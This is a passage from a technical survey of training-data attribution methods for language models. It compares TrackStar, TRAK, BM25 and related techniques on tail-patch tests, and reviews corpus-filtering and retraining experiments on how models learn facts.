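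One search covered 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia introductions, with an average of 2.5 labelled supporting sentences per fact. The labels favour sentences that contain both names, which helps BM25. The other search covered all of C4, which has no labels, so an 11-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to recognise entailment scored each retrieved passage in three-sentence windows. A passage counted as supporting the fact if any window scored at least 0.5.

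The researchers checked 100 passages of each kind by hand, without seeing how the classifier had labeled them. They report a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%. Just over half of the errors were borderline cases, in which the passage implied the fact but arguably did not entail it.

### The tail-patch test

Retraining an 8B model without each passage was impossible, so Chang and colleagues measured influence by adding training instead of removing it. They took the finished model, trained it for one more step on a single retrieved passage, and measured the change in the probability of the answer:

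$$\text{tail-patch}(z,q)=p_{\theta'}(y\mid x)-p_{\theta}(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $\theta'$ are the parameters after the step. Each test restarted from the finished model and kept the original training settings. The score is the change averaged over the top ten passages for each query and then over all queries. A score of +0.90 means the probability rose by 0.90 percentage points on average, for example from 30% to 30.9%.

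They compared TrackStar with TRAK, BM25 and Gecko, an embedding model that places texts with related meanings close together. Neither BM25 nor Gecko uses the model under study. The tail-patch scores are in percentage points:

| Method | Wikipedia: MRR | Recall@10 | Tail-patch | C4: MRR | Recall@10 | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled supporting sentences | – | – | +0.52 | – | – | – |
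| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41 | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 | +0.31 | 0.636 | 0.826 | +0.54 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.02 | – | – | – |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90 | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11 |

Which method does best depends on the measure. BM25 and Gecko are far better at finding text that supports a fact, but TrackStar is far better on the tail-patch test. On that test, even the sentences labelled as supporting the fact raised the probability of the answer only slightly more than half as much as the text TrackStar chose.

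The bias in the Wikipedia labels doesn't explain BM25's lead in MRR, because the lead was even larger on C4, where a classifier judged the passages by their meaning. The classifier's errors are probably too small to account for the lead on C4. But TrackStar did well on C4 for a gradient method. For just over half of the facts, at least one of its top ten passages out of 365 million stated the fact.

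### What each correction adds

Chang and colleagues also ran TrackStar on the Wikipedia sentences with some of its corrections left out. Most of the reduced versions correspond closely to earlier methods, which Chang and colleagues name in their conference slides:

| Corrections | Similar earlier method | MRR | Recall@10 | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | TracIn with one checkpoint | 0.064 | 0.114 | +0.35 |
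| Unit normalisation | Han and Tsvetkov (2022) | 0.266 | 0.358 | +0.65 |
| Unit normalisation, $R_{\text{train}}$ | Choe and colleagues (2024) | 0.290 | 0.399 | +0.85 |
| Unit normalisation, $\sqrt{V}$ | Akyürek and colleagues (2022) | 0.300 | 0.413 | +0.71 |
| Unit normalisation, $\sqrt{V}$, $R_{\text{train}}$ | – | 0.295 | 0.406 | +0.87 |
| Unit normalisation, $\sqrt{V}$, mixed $R$ | TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90 |

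Unit normalisation makes the largest difference. After that, $\sqrt{V}$ and $R_{\text{train}}$ raise the MRR by similar amounts, and using both is no better than using one. Their effects overlap because dividing by $\sqrt{V}$ is a simple Hessian correction that rescales each parameter separately and ignores how parameters vary together. $R_{\text{train}}$ improves the tail-patch score more than $\sqrt{V}$ does.

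The mixed matrix raised the MRR by almost a quarter, from 0.295 to 0.365, but raised the tail-patch score only from 0.87 to 0.90. Two rankings can therefore do almost equally well on the tail-patch test even though one ranks supporting documents considerably higher. This makes it hard to read a low MRR as a measure of how little a model depends on supporting documents, because the MRR partly reflects how the method chooses between documents that are about equally useful to the model.

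On C4, removing $R$ lowered the MRR from 0.338 to 0.252, but the tail-patch score only from 2.11 to 1.95. Removing unit normalisation as well lowered the tail-patch score to 0.04.

These corrections may make the scores less useful for other purposes. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, trained GPT2-small, a model with 124 million parameters, on 100 random halves of a Wikipedia dataset and measured how well each method's scores predicted the resulting losses, as Park and colleagues had done for TRAK. The rank correlation was 0.26 for TrackStar and 0.31 for LoGRA, the method of Choe and colleagues, with gradients shortened to the same length. One possible reason for TrackStar's lower correlation is unit normalisation, which discards the size of a document's gradient. The length of the shortened gradients mattered more than the choice between these two methods, since making them one-sixteenth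 as long cut the correlation to about 0.13 for TrackStar and 0.14 for LoGRA.

### The collapse of TRAK

The version of TRAK that had an MRR of 0.001 scored 0.401 on small candidate sets like those of the earlier studies. This is close to the 0.42 that Park and colleagues had reported, so the low score was not the result of a faulty reimplementation.

Such a fall is possible because the search covers more sentences. If one in a thousand unrelated sentences scores higher than the best supporting sentence, the expected number of such sentences is 0.3 among 300 candidates but 19,600 among 19.6 million.

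But BM25 and TrackStar did not collapse when searching the same 19.6 million sentences. Chang and colleagues traced most of TRAK's problem to two design choices. TRAK lacks unit normalisation, and it applies its confidence factor, one minus the average probability of the tokens, to a document's whole score. The factor ranged only from 0.6 to 1.0, so it hardly changed the ranking and could not reduce the weight that log-odds gradients give to tokens the model predicts easily. Applying the factor to each token separately raised the MRR from 0.001 to 0.122.

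TRAK can also fail on smaller datasets when many documents support the same fact. In Yu and colleagues' test with invented functions, it found about 90% of the supporting documents when each fact had one, and fewer than 10% when each fact had fifty. Yu and colleagues improved the results on their much smaller datasets by dropping the confidence factor, so that tokens the model had already learned kept their full weight. This was nearly the opposite of Chang and colleagues' remedy. Chang and colleagues found that using loss or log-odds gradients made little difference as long as they applied the confidence factor to each token. They did not report results for TrackStar with log-odds gradients and no confidence factor.

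### Larger models and longer training

TrackStar's MRR on the Wikipedia sentences rose with model size and as training went on. Chang and colleagues concluded that more capable models rely more on texts that state the facts. The finding that fewer answers appeared in the top documents for a 35B model than for a 7B one doesn't contradict this, because the two models answered mostly different questions.

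The trend may be stronger than it looks, because all three models' gradients were compressed to the same size, 65,536 numbers, which probably hurt the largest model's results most. That model still had the highest MRR.

The explanation is less certain. A better model is more likely to represent "Marie Curie" and "Madame Curie" similarly, so the gradient of a paraphrase will be more similar to the gradient of the query. The MRR would then rise because the scores are a more reliable measure of whether a document supports a fact, even if the larger model learned its facts from the same mixture of documents as the smaller one.

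Results within the 8B model also don't fit a simple account of reliance. The MRR was slightly lower for facts the model got right (0.358) than for facts it got wrong (0.379). We would expect the opposite if a high MRR meant that the model had learned a fact from supporting text. Chang and colleagues suggest saturation as the reason, which is plausible but would mean that the MRR depends on the state of the gradients as well as on where the knowledge came from.

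### Whether the test favours gradient methods

The case for separating influence from support rests mainly on the tail-patch scores, and a tail-patch step is close to what gradient methods calculate. In a small Adafactor step of size $\eta$ on a passage $z$, the parameters move by about $-\eta\,\nabla L(z)/\sqrt{V}$. The loss on the query then changes by about

$$-\eta\;\nabla L(q)\cdot\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

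This is a dot product of two gradients with part of TrackStar's optimiser correction. TrackStar corrects both gradients, so it divides by $V$ in total. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) derives both gradient dot products and influence functions as approximations to further training of a finished model. A method that predicts the effect of one more training step should have an advantage over BM25, which does not use the model.

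However, the resemblance doesn't guarantee a good score. The plain dot product is closest to the formula above, but it scored lower than BM25 on the Wikipedia sentences. On C4, the dot product with the optimiser correction scored 0.04, while BM25 scored 0.83. The formula can be badly wrong for passages with large gradients, because the shortened gradients are noisy and a real training step isn't infinitely small.

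BM25 performed much better than TrackStar in a different setting. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia introductions and had it write 25 sentences. They took one training step on the passages each method ranked highest and measured the change in each sentence's probability, as a percentage of its original value. With one passage, the average change was 159% for BM25, 3.9% for TrackStar and 1.6% for a random passage. With ten passages, TrackStar was no better than random.

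That comparison differs from Chang and colleagues' in several ways. The queries were whole sentences, so a passage that repeats much of the wording can have a very large effect, and BM25 is good at finding such passages. The measure also counts a fall in probability as a success, and Berdoz and colleagues left out the part of $R$ that comes from the queries. Their result shows that a test of this kind can favour a search engine over a gradient method, but it doesn't overturn TrackStar's lead for short factual answers.

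Comparing tail-patch scores with the results of retraining is a more useful check. Li and colleagues did this on GPT2-small, using a variant of the score that takes one step on all the top passages together, as *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) had done. Among gradient methods, those that better predicted the results of retraining also had higher tail-patch scores, in a nearly straight line. The method that deviated most was the only one that didn't use gradients, and instead compared the model's internal representations. They suspect this is because it doesn't select passages by how much they would change the parameters in a single step.

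Berdoz and colleagues included search methods in a retraining check, in which they removed up to 100 top passages for each of four sentences written by a model trained on literary texts. Removing the passages chosen by their own method raised the loss more than removing those chosen by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar. This broadly agrees with their tail-patch results, but four sentences are too few to settle much. The tail-patch test therefore has reasonable support for comparing gradient methods with each other, but much less for comparing them with BM25 or labelled sentences, as Chang and colleagues did.

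### A test of the finished model

The tail-patch test can also mislead because it measures what a passage would add to the finished model, which can differ from what the passage contributed during training. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) that text that helped to form an ability may add little once the model has learned from it. By the end of training, the 8B model had seen every C4 passage twice. If it had learned Marie Curie's birthplace from a biography, a third reading might hardly change its answer, and the biography would then get a low tail-patch score.

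Chang and colleagues' further results on the Wikipedia sentences allow a partial test of this, and of two other doubts. The scores are again in percentage points:

| Condition | Labelled sentences | BM25 | Gecko | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test (original prompts, top ten) | +0.52 | +0.41 | +0.31 | +0.90 |
| Facts the model gets right | +0.32 | +0.30 | +0.21 | +0.69 |
| Facts the model gets wrong | +1.10 | +0.66 | +0.54 | +1.42 |
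| Top result only (k = 1) | +0.89 | +0.81 | +0.94 | +1.90 |
| Prompt "X was born in" | +0.55 | +0.57 | +0.30 | +1.16 |
| Prompt "The birthplace of X is" | +0.39 | +0.22 | +0.01 | +0.79 |

TrackStar's choices raised the probability of the answer 2.2 times as much as the labelled sentences did for facts that the model got right, but only 1.3 times as much for facts that it got wrong. So when the model hadn't yet learned a fact, sentences that state it were nearly as useful as TrackStar's choices. Much of the gap in the main test therefore seems to come from facts that the model already knew.

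Each fact had only 2.5 labelled sentences on average, so even a perfect search engine would have to fill most of its top ten with sentences that don't state the fact, which would lower its average score. Using only the top result (k = 1) avoids this problem. BM25 and Gecko then did about as well as the labelled sentences, but TrackStar still scored about twice as high as any of the three.

The original prompts end in somewhat unnatural phrases such as "was born in the city of:", so TrackStar might have won by finding text that helped with the phrasing. But its lead held when Chang and colleagues used plainer prompts, and when they moved the subject towards the end. The table gives the versions for birthplaces. BM25 and Gecko kept their lead in MRR with every wording. TrackStar's MRR fell from 0.365 to 0.331 with the plainer prompts and 0.299 with the subject near the end, so how well it finds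 support depends somewhat on how the prompt is worded.

Another limitation of the Wikipedia results is that the models were trained on C4, which may not include the Wikipedia sentences. A sentence that the model never saw cannot have influenced it, so these scores show only how training on the sentence now would affect the model. The C4 search avoids this problem because every candidate was training data, and TrackStar's lead over BM25 on the tail-patch test was slightly larger there. But C4 has no labelled set of supporting passages, so only the Wikipedia results allow a direct comparison between sentences that state a fact and those TrackStar chose.

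These objections don't affect the tail-patch results, because those steps measured the rise in probability directly, while TrackStar's score is an estimate. For this model, many documents that don't state a fact raise the probability of the right answer more than a sentence that does, at least when the model trains on them at the end. The tail-patch steps don't show whether the model originally learned its answers from such documents. Finding out would require training it again without them.

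## What the top-ranked documents contain when they do not state the fact

Many of the passages that TrackStar ranked highest in C4, the web text used to train the 8B model, don't state the fact. Chang and colleagues sorted the top ten passages for each query by content. They used a classifier to find the passages that entail the fact, and string matching to check whether the others contained both the subject and the answer, only one, or neither. They also counted partial matches, where a passage contains at least one word of a name, such as a surname.

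For moderately frequent facts, whose subject and answer appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages of the corpus, close to 40% of the top ten passages entailed the fact. About another 40% matched at least part of the subject or the answer, and about a fifth matched neither. Across all facts, 62% of the top-ranked passages contained at least one word of the answer.

A passage can easily count as a partial match. If the answer is "United States", a passage about Manchester United would count. C4 passages can be up to 2,048 tokens long, so some will contain a word of the answer by chance. The 62% is therefore weaker evidence about why the passages ranked highly than it seems.

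Chang and colleagues printed the top passage for each of ten randomly chosen queries, and only one plainly states the fact. For a query about the cast of *Happily Divorced*, that passage calls Fran Drescher the show's star. For the query about the television cook Rachael Ray's citizenship, the top passage is the title "The Rachael Ray Show - Snack of the Day", printed twice, and a copyright notice. For the claim that the French singer Michel Sardou works as an actor, the top passage is a long account of the spotlights on one of his concert tours.

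### Answer priors

A model trained on nothing about a person can still answer that the person speaks English, because "English" is a common answer to questions about languages. The answer prior is this tendency to give a certain answer regardless of the subject. Chang and colleagues suggest that many passages, especially those that mention the answer, rank highly because they strengthen this prior.

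The effect on the query depends on the probability the model already gives the answer. Suppose that training on a passage raises the logit of "English" by 0.1 in every context. If "English" is the answer, a probability of 0.20 rises to about 0.216, while a probability of 0.90 rises only to about 0.909. A passage that only repeats the answer can therefore have a real effect on a query for which the model's prediction is uncertain.

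When given the prompt "Présent is in the following language:", the model wrongly answered "English" instead of "French". The third-ranked passage was a string of website notices, each saying that an entry "is only available in" some list of languages ending with "English and All Languages". The passage doesn't mention *Présent*, but it repeatedly puts "English" where the name of a language belongs, a pattern the model could learn and then repeat in its answer. Chang and colleagues discuss this result as a case of noise from a repetitive text, and add that it may also reflect the answer prior. We can't tell from the ranking alone which explanation is right.

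### Guesses from names, similar things and partial inferences

For less common facts, partial matches took up more of the top ten. The model correctly completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of:" with "Addis Ababa", the capital of Ethiopia. The top passage was a biography of another Alemayehu, a professor in California who writes about human rights in Ethiopia. The second was a reader's comment on a song called "Addis Ababa Bete", by the singer Alemayehu Eshete. Neither mentions Shumye. These passages suggest that a model could get the answer right without knowing anything about him, because Alemayehu is an Ethiopian name and Addis Ababa is a likely place for an Ethiopian to die.

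The random sample contains similar cases. For a query about Lars Johansson, who speaks Swedish, the top passage was a family-history entry for Lars Johan Larsson, whose wife was called Johansdotter. For Jean-Baptiste Forest, born in Paris, the top passage was a story about Jean-Baptiste Le Divelec, who turned a Stanley Kubrick film into 569 animated images. The names are some evidence for "Swedish" and "Paris", although neither printed passage contains the answer.

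Other top-ranked passages describe something of the same type as the subject of the prompt. For the prompt "Munich Symphony Orchestra originated in the following country:", with the answer "Germany", the top passage was the catalogue entry for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. The entry contains neither "Munich" nor "Germany". Chang and colleagues suspect saturation. The model probably learned early in training that Munich is in Germany, which would let a catalogue entry outrank passages that state this fact.

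Sometimes the passage supplies a premise from which a reader can infer the fact. A query about the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema returned a short biography that says he was born in Amsterdam and had ancestors from the Netherlands, but doesn't mention his language. A reader could still very reasonably conclude that it was Dutch. The classifier marked the passage as not entailing the fact, but an annotator could well have disagreed under the 2005 definition of entailment, which accepts inferences that people would typically make. Some of the gap between influence and support therefore depends on which inferences count as entailment.

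Chang and colleagues found relatively few passages that seemed to have no connection with the query. In one such case, the query was "Cadillac was formed in the city of:", with the answer "Detroit", and the top result was an announcement for a podcast about comics.

Oddly, supporting passages were also less common for the most frequent facts, those with at least 10,000 passages containing both names. Saturation may be part of the reason. Another part is that some of these "facts" are artifacts of the dataset, such as "City is located in the following country:", where the subject is an ordinary noun and no passage can properly support an answer.

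### When the model's answer is wrong

All but one of these examples concern the answer that the dataset lists as correct. Someone debugging a model would want to find the sources of its mistakes, so Chang and colleagues also searched for passages behind the 8B model's wrong answers to 1,592 queries. For 28.5% of these queries, at least one of the top ten passages entailed the wrong answer. Such passages made up 7.1% of all results, an average of about two and a half for each query that had any.

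Many of the top-ranked documents were not sources of error. The model gave Ricky Gervais's occupation as actor. The dataset lists only "comedian", though he is both. The model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom instead of Australia, but both countries have a Victoria Park. For the meaningless query about "City", the top passage gave the postcode of Many, a town in Louisiana.

A much larger share of the passages behind wrong answers were partial matches. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was often guessing from partial information. That seems likely, since a wrong answer must have another source if no false statement of it was in the training data. If so, someone who searches a ranking for the misleading page behind an error will often not find one.

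### Filtering facts out of a corpus

The explanations so far come from reading the passages, which is weak evidence because a reader can nearly always think of a reason why a passage might have helped. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues reported an experiment in which they knew which sentences stated a fact or might have taught it, and had trained a model without those sentences.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on two corpora: 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text called Common Corpus and 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The facts came from BEAR, a benchmark of 7,731 facts in which a model chooses among an average of 32 possible answers. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for all three wordings of the question. They considered only facts whose two entities occur together at least ten times in the corpus, since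 a model has little chance of learning the others.

For each of these facts the model had learned, they removed every sentence that mentions both entities, including under other names. They also removed sentences that mention only one of the two, unless that entity appears at least 30,000 times. Deleting every mention of France, for example, would have changed the whole corpus. They then trained a second model on the rest. If the first model knew a fact and the second did not, they concluded that the first had learned it from the removed sentences.

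The numbers of facts below marked "about" follow from the published percentages.

| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Facts considered | 601 | 3,221 |
| Accuracy with the full corpus | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Accuracy with the filtered corpus | 15.1% | 17.3% |
| Facts only the full model knew | 52 | 261 |
| Facts both models knew | about 61 | about 399 |
| Facts only the filtered model knew | about 30 | about 158 |

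Accuracy fell by only 3.7 and 3.2 points. Even with every sentence the filter found removed from their training data, the models still answered correctly on more than half of the facts that the full models got right. Removing sentences had a much larger effect on grammar. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences that correctly used words like "anymore", which normally need a negation, accuracy on such words fell from 86% to 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

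The last row of the table is also a problem for the test. On Wikipedia, the filtered model knew about 158 facts that the full model did not. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the removal of competing answers. With fewer mentions of Warsaw in the corpus, for example, the model can become more likely to answer "Prague" when asked for the Czech capital. But two training runs differ by chance, and the researchers trained only one model on each version of the corpus. If chance caused most of the 158 gains, it would have caused about as many losses, so many of the 261 facts would have been lost without any filtering. A second run on the full corpus would show how many facts are lost by chance.

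### The contrast score

For the facts that passed the test, Sindlinger and colleagues asked whether attribution methods find the removed sentences. They ranked sentences by a contrast score, which is the influence on the right answer minus the influence on a wrong one:

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, q_{\text{right}}) - I(z, q_{\text{wrong}})$$

The two queries differ only in the answer, for example "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie was born in Paris". A sentence that only teaches the model to name a city after "was born in" should help both equally, so its contributions should cancel.

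The output layer shows how far this works. The model makes one prediction after "Marie Curie was born in", so the two queries have the same hidden vector and the same probabilities $p$. Their errors are $p - e_{\text{right}}$ and $p - e_{\text{wrong}}$. Subtracting one from the other removes $p$, and for a single token in a document the contrast score becomes

$$\Delta I = \left(\delta^d_{\text{wrong}} - \delta^d_{\text{right}}\right)\left(h^q\cdot h^d\right)$$

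where $\delta^d$ is the document's error on each of the two answers. Take the sentence "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm", and suppose that the model gave "Warsaw" and "Paris" a probability of 0.1 each before the last word. The error on both is 0.1, so the score is zero however similar the contexts are. Now take "Heavy snow closed the airport in Warsaw", and suppose that the model gave "Warsaw" 0.01 and "Paris" 0.02. The errors are −0.99 and 0.02, and with a context match of 0.2 the score is 1.01 × 0.2 = 0.20.

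The contrast score keeps the effect of the answer prior but cancels the effect of the template, though less exactly with unit normalisation. The same thing happens in a more extreme form with BM25, because the words that the two queries share drop out of the subtraction and only the answer words remain. BM25 then scores a sentence that mentions only the right answer about as highly as one that mentions both entities. It did worse than the gradient methods on facts, but improved a great deal when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the right answer alone.

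### What ranked in the top ten

On average, the removed sentences had higher contrast scores than the rest of the corpus. But even with the best method, at most 35% of the top ten contained both entities for the model trained on Common Corpus, and at most 26% for the one trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best on facts. K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian as EK-FAC does but without the final correction, was close behind. Plain gradient similarity came last.

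These figures probably overstate how well the methods work, because Sindlinger and colleagues scored only a random sample of 5 million sentences, plus all the removed sentences for the fact in question. If the average Wikipedia sentence has 25 tokens, a full search would include roughly 38 times as many unrelated sentences.

They then examined the Wikipedia results for K-FAC in more detail. The categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

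| Content of the sentence | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| One of the two entities | 66% |
| Both entities | 19% |
| No finite verb, usually with one of the entities | 22% |
| The relation's wording with a different answer | 4–9% |
| The relation's wording with no entity | 2–13% |

Sentences that mention both entities are rare in any corpus, so 19% is far more than chance would give. If 50 of the 5 million candidates mention both, a random top ten would include one of them about once in 10,000 attempts. The methods clearly respond to the fact or to something closely tied to it, but they don't rank the sentences a person would choose at the top.

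Not all of the 66% are mistakes, either. For less common entities, the filter also removed sentences that mention only one entity, because they might help teach the fact, but these sentences are not counted as successes. For example, a sentence that calls Curie a Polish physicist would count as a miss, though it makes "Warsaw" a better guess.

The high ranking of the verbless fragments is harder to defend. One example is "Buenos Aires, October 23.", the sort of line that opens a news report. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the ranking to unit normalisation, which gives a single mention more weight when the text contains little else. This is the opposite of dilution, since a fragment that names one city has hardly any irrelevant tokens. The catalogue entry for the Amsterdam orchestra was also short and verbless, so the same effect may have raised its rank.

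Sentences with the relation's wording but the wrong answer, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany for a query about France, made up less than a tenth of the top-ten sentences. The contrast score would suppress such sentences, but Sindlinger and colleagues report that ranking facts by the right answer alone gives fairly similar results. In their models, then, a shared name explains many more of the top-ranked sentences than shared wording does.

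### Support that a filter leaves behind

Removing every sentence that contains both names in a fact may leave text that still states the fact. A biography might introduce Marie Curie in one sentence and continue with "She was born in Warsaw" in the next. Neither sentence contains both names, but together they state the fact. A model that still knows the fact after the removal may therefore have learned it from such passages, rather than from unrelated sentences that each contain only one of the names.

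Documents often refer to an entity without using its full name. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, marked every mention of an entity in the English Wikipedia, including pronouns and descriptions. An article about an American football player, for example, refers to the Buffalo Bills as "Buffalo", "the Bills" and "the team". A search for the full name misses these, and a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city. Of the 400 million mentions they marked, their tool for linking pronouns and descriptions to names found 310 million, though other tools had found some of these too. But they also found that models learn facts better when the text names the entities explicitly, so the documents missed by a filter that searches for names are likely to be weaker evidence than the ones it removes.

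Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, met the same difficulty without removing any training text. They trained eight small models on Wikipedia and counted the sentences that mention both entities in each BEAR fact. They found none for 966 facts, yet the models still chose the right answer for 14% to 19% of these, compared with the few per cent expected from random guessing. Accuracy rose with the number of matching sentences, reaching 74% to 92% for the facts with the most. Christoph and colleagues offer three explanations for the correct answers on facts with no matches: educated guesses, help from related facts, and sentences that their simple matching missed. Only an experiment that changes the training text can distinguish between these explanations.

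### Replacing whole documents

Removing whole documents avoids the problem of facts spread over two sentences. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, did this with OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. They looked for facts that a model first got right at one checkpoint and kept getting right long afterwards. Then they went back to the previous checkpoint, replaced some of the documents that came next, and repeated that stretch of training.

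In one version, the researchers replaced every document that mentions both the subject and the answer (0.5% to 4.7% of the text in that stretch), and in the other, every document that mentions either (17% to 44%). They compared the results with a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation, which scores roughly what a model with only an answer prior would.

Removing the documents that mention both names lowered accuracy, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above the baseline, depending on the model and training stage. The models did not learn the facts at all when every mention of either name was removed. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case, so the larger removal had not simply damaged the models.

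The difference between the two versions is the best evidence in these studies that documents with only one of the names help a model learn an answer, but it has limits. Nadkarni and colleagues changed only one short stretch of training, and the models may already have learned part of each fact from earlier documents. They would then have needed only a little more practice with either name to get the answer right, which is different from learning the fact from single-name documents alone. Some documents in the single-name group may also have referred to the missing entity by another name. And because the experiment replaced up to 44% of the text, it can't show which of those documents mattered.

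In a further experiment, the researchers used BM25, a search method that matches words, to find the 1,000 documents closest to each multiple-choice science or general-knowledge question and its answer, then replaced those documents. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter model fell from 90% to 48%. It fell only to 59% when they chose the documents with DPR, a search method that compares meanings. Replacing BM25's choices lowered accuracy more than replacing DPR's for both models on all three sets of questions. It's unlikely that all 1,000 documents answered the question, so documents that share its vocabulary probably do have some influence as a group.

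### An experiment with two languages

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested facts at a later stage of training, with less risk that the model had already seen them. They continued training an English model on 60 billion tokens of Persian text, after removing sentences about 500 facts from that text. The test questions were in Persian and had five possible answers. The wrong answers were similar to the right one. For example, if a person was born in an Iranian city, the wrong answers were other large Iranian cities.

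Each model might have learned some of the facts from English, so the last column below covers only the facts it got wrong in English, a little under half of the total.

| Persian training text | Text removed | Accuracy, all facts | Accuracy, facts wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Persian training | – | 26.0% | 24.1% |
| Full text | 0% | 46.6% | 32.1% |
| Random other sentences removed | 7.8% | 47.2% | 30.1% |
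| Sentences with subject and answer removed | 0.6% | 40.0% | 30.1% |
| All sentences with the subject removed | 8.5% | 32.4% | 24.4% |
| Sentences with the subject replaced by neutral ones | 8.1% | 28.0% | 19.7% |

In the last column, removing the sentences with both names left accuracy at 30.1%, the same as removing random sentences unrelated to the facts. Removing every sentence with the subject lowered it to 24.4%, almost exactly that of the model with no Persian training. These differences are small, since one percentage point is only two or three facts, but the results for all 500 facts have the same pattern. Persian training added 20.6 points to the score. Removing the sentences with both names took away about a third of that gain, and removing all sentences with the subject took away more than two thirds.

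Removing sentences that mention the subject without the answer therefore has a large effect. Oji and colleagues think the model had learned facts from whole documents, where the subject appears in one sentence and the answer in another. In that case, the surviving answers came from documents that do state the fact, and a sentence about the subject would be influential because it identifies who the next sentence is about.

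The neutral sentences also showed that seeing the subject's name often was not enough to teach the model the fact. These sentences included the name but said nothing informative about the subject, and the model did even worse with them than when the name was missing altogether. Oji and colleagues suggest that repeating such sentences may have weakened what the model knew from English, or that the repetition itself did harm.

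The experiment also gives some support to the idea that models guess from names. The model that had never seen the subjects in Persian was 42.4% accurate when the wrong options were random and 32.4% accurate when they were close to the right one. With random options, a Persian name is often enough to pick out the only Iranian city. The model could have guessed its answer about Alemayehu Shumye in the same way.

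### Evidence about a class and evidence about one document

These retraining studies show the effect of removing thousands of documents of one kind from the training data. An attribution ranking estimates the influence of individual documents, and the studies' results are not evidence that those estimates are correct.

Suppose that 10,000 sentences mention Warsaw but not Marie Curie, and that a model trained without them gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.40 on the Curie query instead of 0.60. The loss rises by 0.41, so the sentences matter as a class, but the average sentence contributes only about 0.00004 to that increase. If an attribution method ranks the snow report first, the ranking implies that this sentence had far more effect than each of the other 9,999. Removing all 10,000 sentences can't show whether that is true or whether the method picked the snow report because it is short.

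Conversely, a class of documents could have almost no effect on average and still include one from which the model learned something important. The weak effect of Sindlinger and colleagues' filter therefore doesn't show that any particular sentence it removed was unimportant.

Testing the ranking itself would take two more training runs. In both, researchers would remove the same number of sentences that mention only the answer. They would remove the highest-ranked ones in the first run and randomly chosen ones of similar length in the second. If accuracy fell equally in both runs, the ranking would be no more useful than knowing that such sentences matter. Each effect would be tiny, so the test would need many queries and several repeats of each run.

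In their studies, Nadkarni, Oji, Sindlinger and their colleagues all chose which documents to remove by the names or words in them, not by attribution scores. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that researchers could use influence functions instead.

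## How much of the gap is error in the method (2025 to 2026)

Testing whether a method ranks individual documents correctly requires answers whose sources are known in advance. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues published a benchmark for this, the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT). They taught a model invented facts, so only documents they had written could have taught it the answers. Most gradient methods failed to find those documents. Two changes to the calculation made several methods almost perfect on one task, so error in the method caused much of their failure on that task.

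### Invented functions and invented rules

The model was Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. In the first task, it learned functions that each always return a single value. The function f7, for example, returns v7 for any input. Yu and colleagues added the names and values to the model's vocabulary as new tokens, so the model could not have learned anything about them in pretraining. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the training documents, which were about 140 words each and included tutorials, cheat sheets and sets of software tests.

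The queries looked like "The output of f7(67) is". No supporting document contained the phrase "the output of" or used an input between 1 and 100, and every query did both. The model therefore could not have memorised the sentence and had to apply what it had learned.

In the second task, the model learned to sort objects into two queues, Cedar and Birch. One rule sends luggage with a red strap to Birch and all other luggage to Cedar. Each document described eight pieces of luggage, gave the queue for each, and stated the rule. The query described an item with a noun and a combination of properties that appeared in none of the documents.

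Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, usually with 50 facts. In a separate version of the function task, they added one distractor for every supporting document. Each distractor is a single line, such as "The output of g7(31) is v7", that has the query's wording and the right answer but is about another function.

Recall is the share of a fact's supporting documents that rank in the top N, where N is the number of those documents. For a fact with 50 supporting documents, N is 50. A random ranking gives a recall of 0.01 or 0.02.

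| Method | Functions, 1 document per fact | Functions, 50 documents per fact | Functions with distractors, average | Rules, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| TracIn | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

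A failure to learn the functions can't explain the low recall. Without distractors, the models answered 89% of the test questions correctly with one document per function and 100% with five or more.

Part of TRAK's collapse comes from compression. The version in the table compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers. With 126,976 numbers, its recall at 50 documents per fact was 0.51 instead of 0.07, but distractors still reduced it to almost zero. EK-FAC does not compress the gradients, but its recall also fell when the corpus grew. With ten documents per function, it fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the number of functions rose from 50 to 100.

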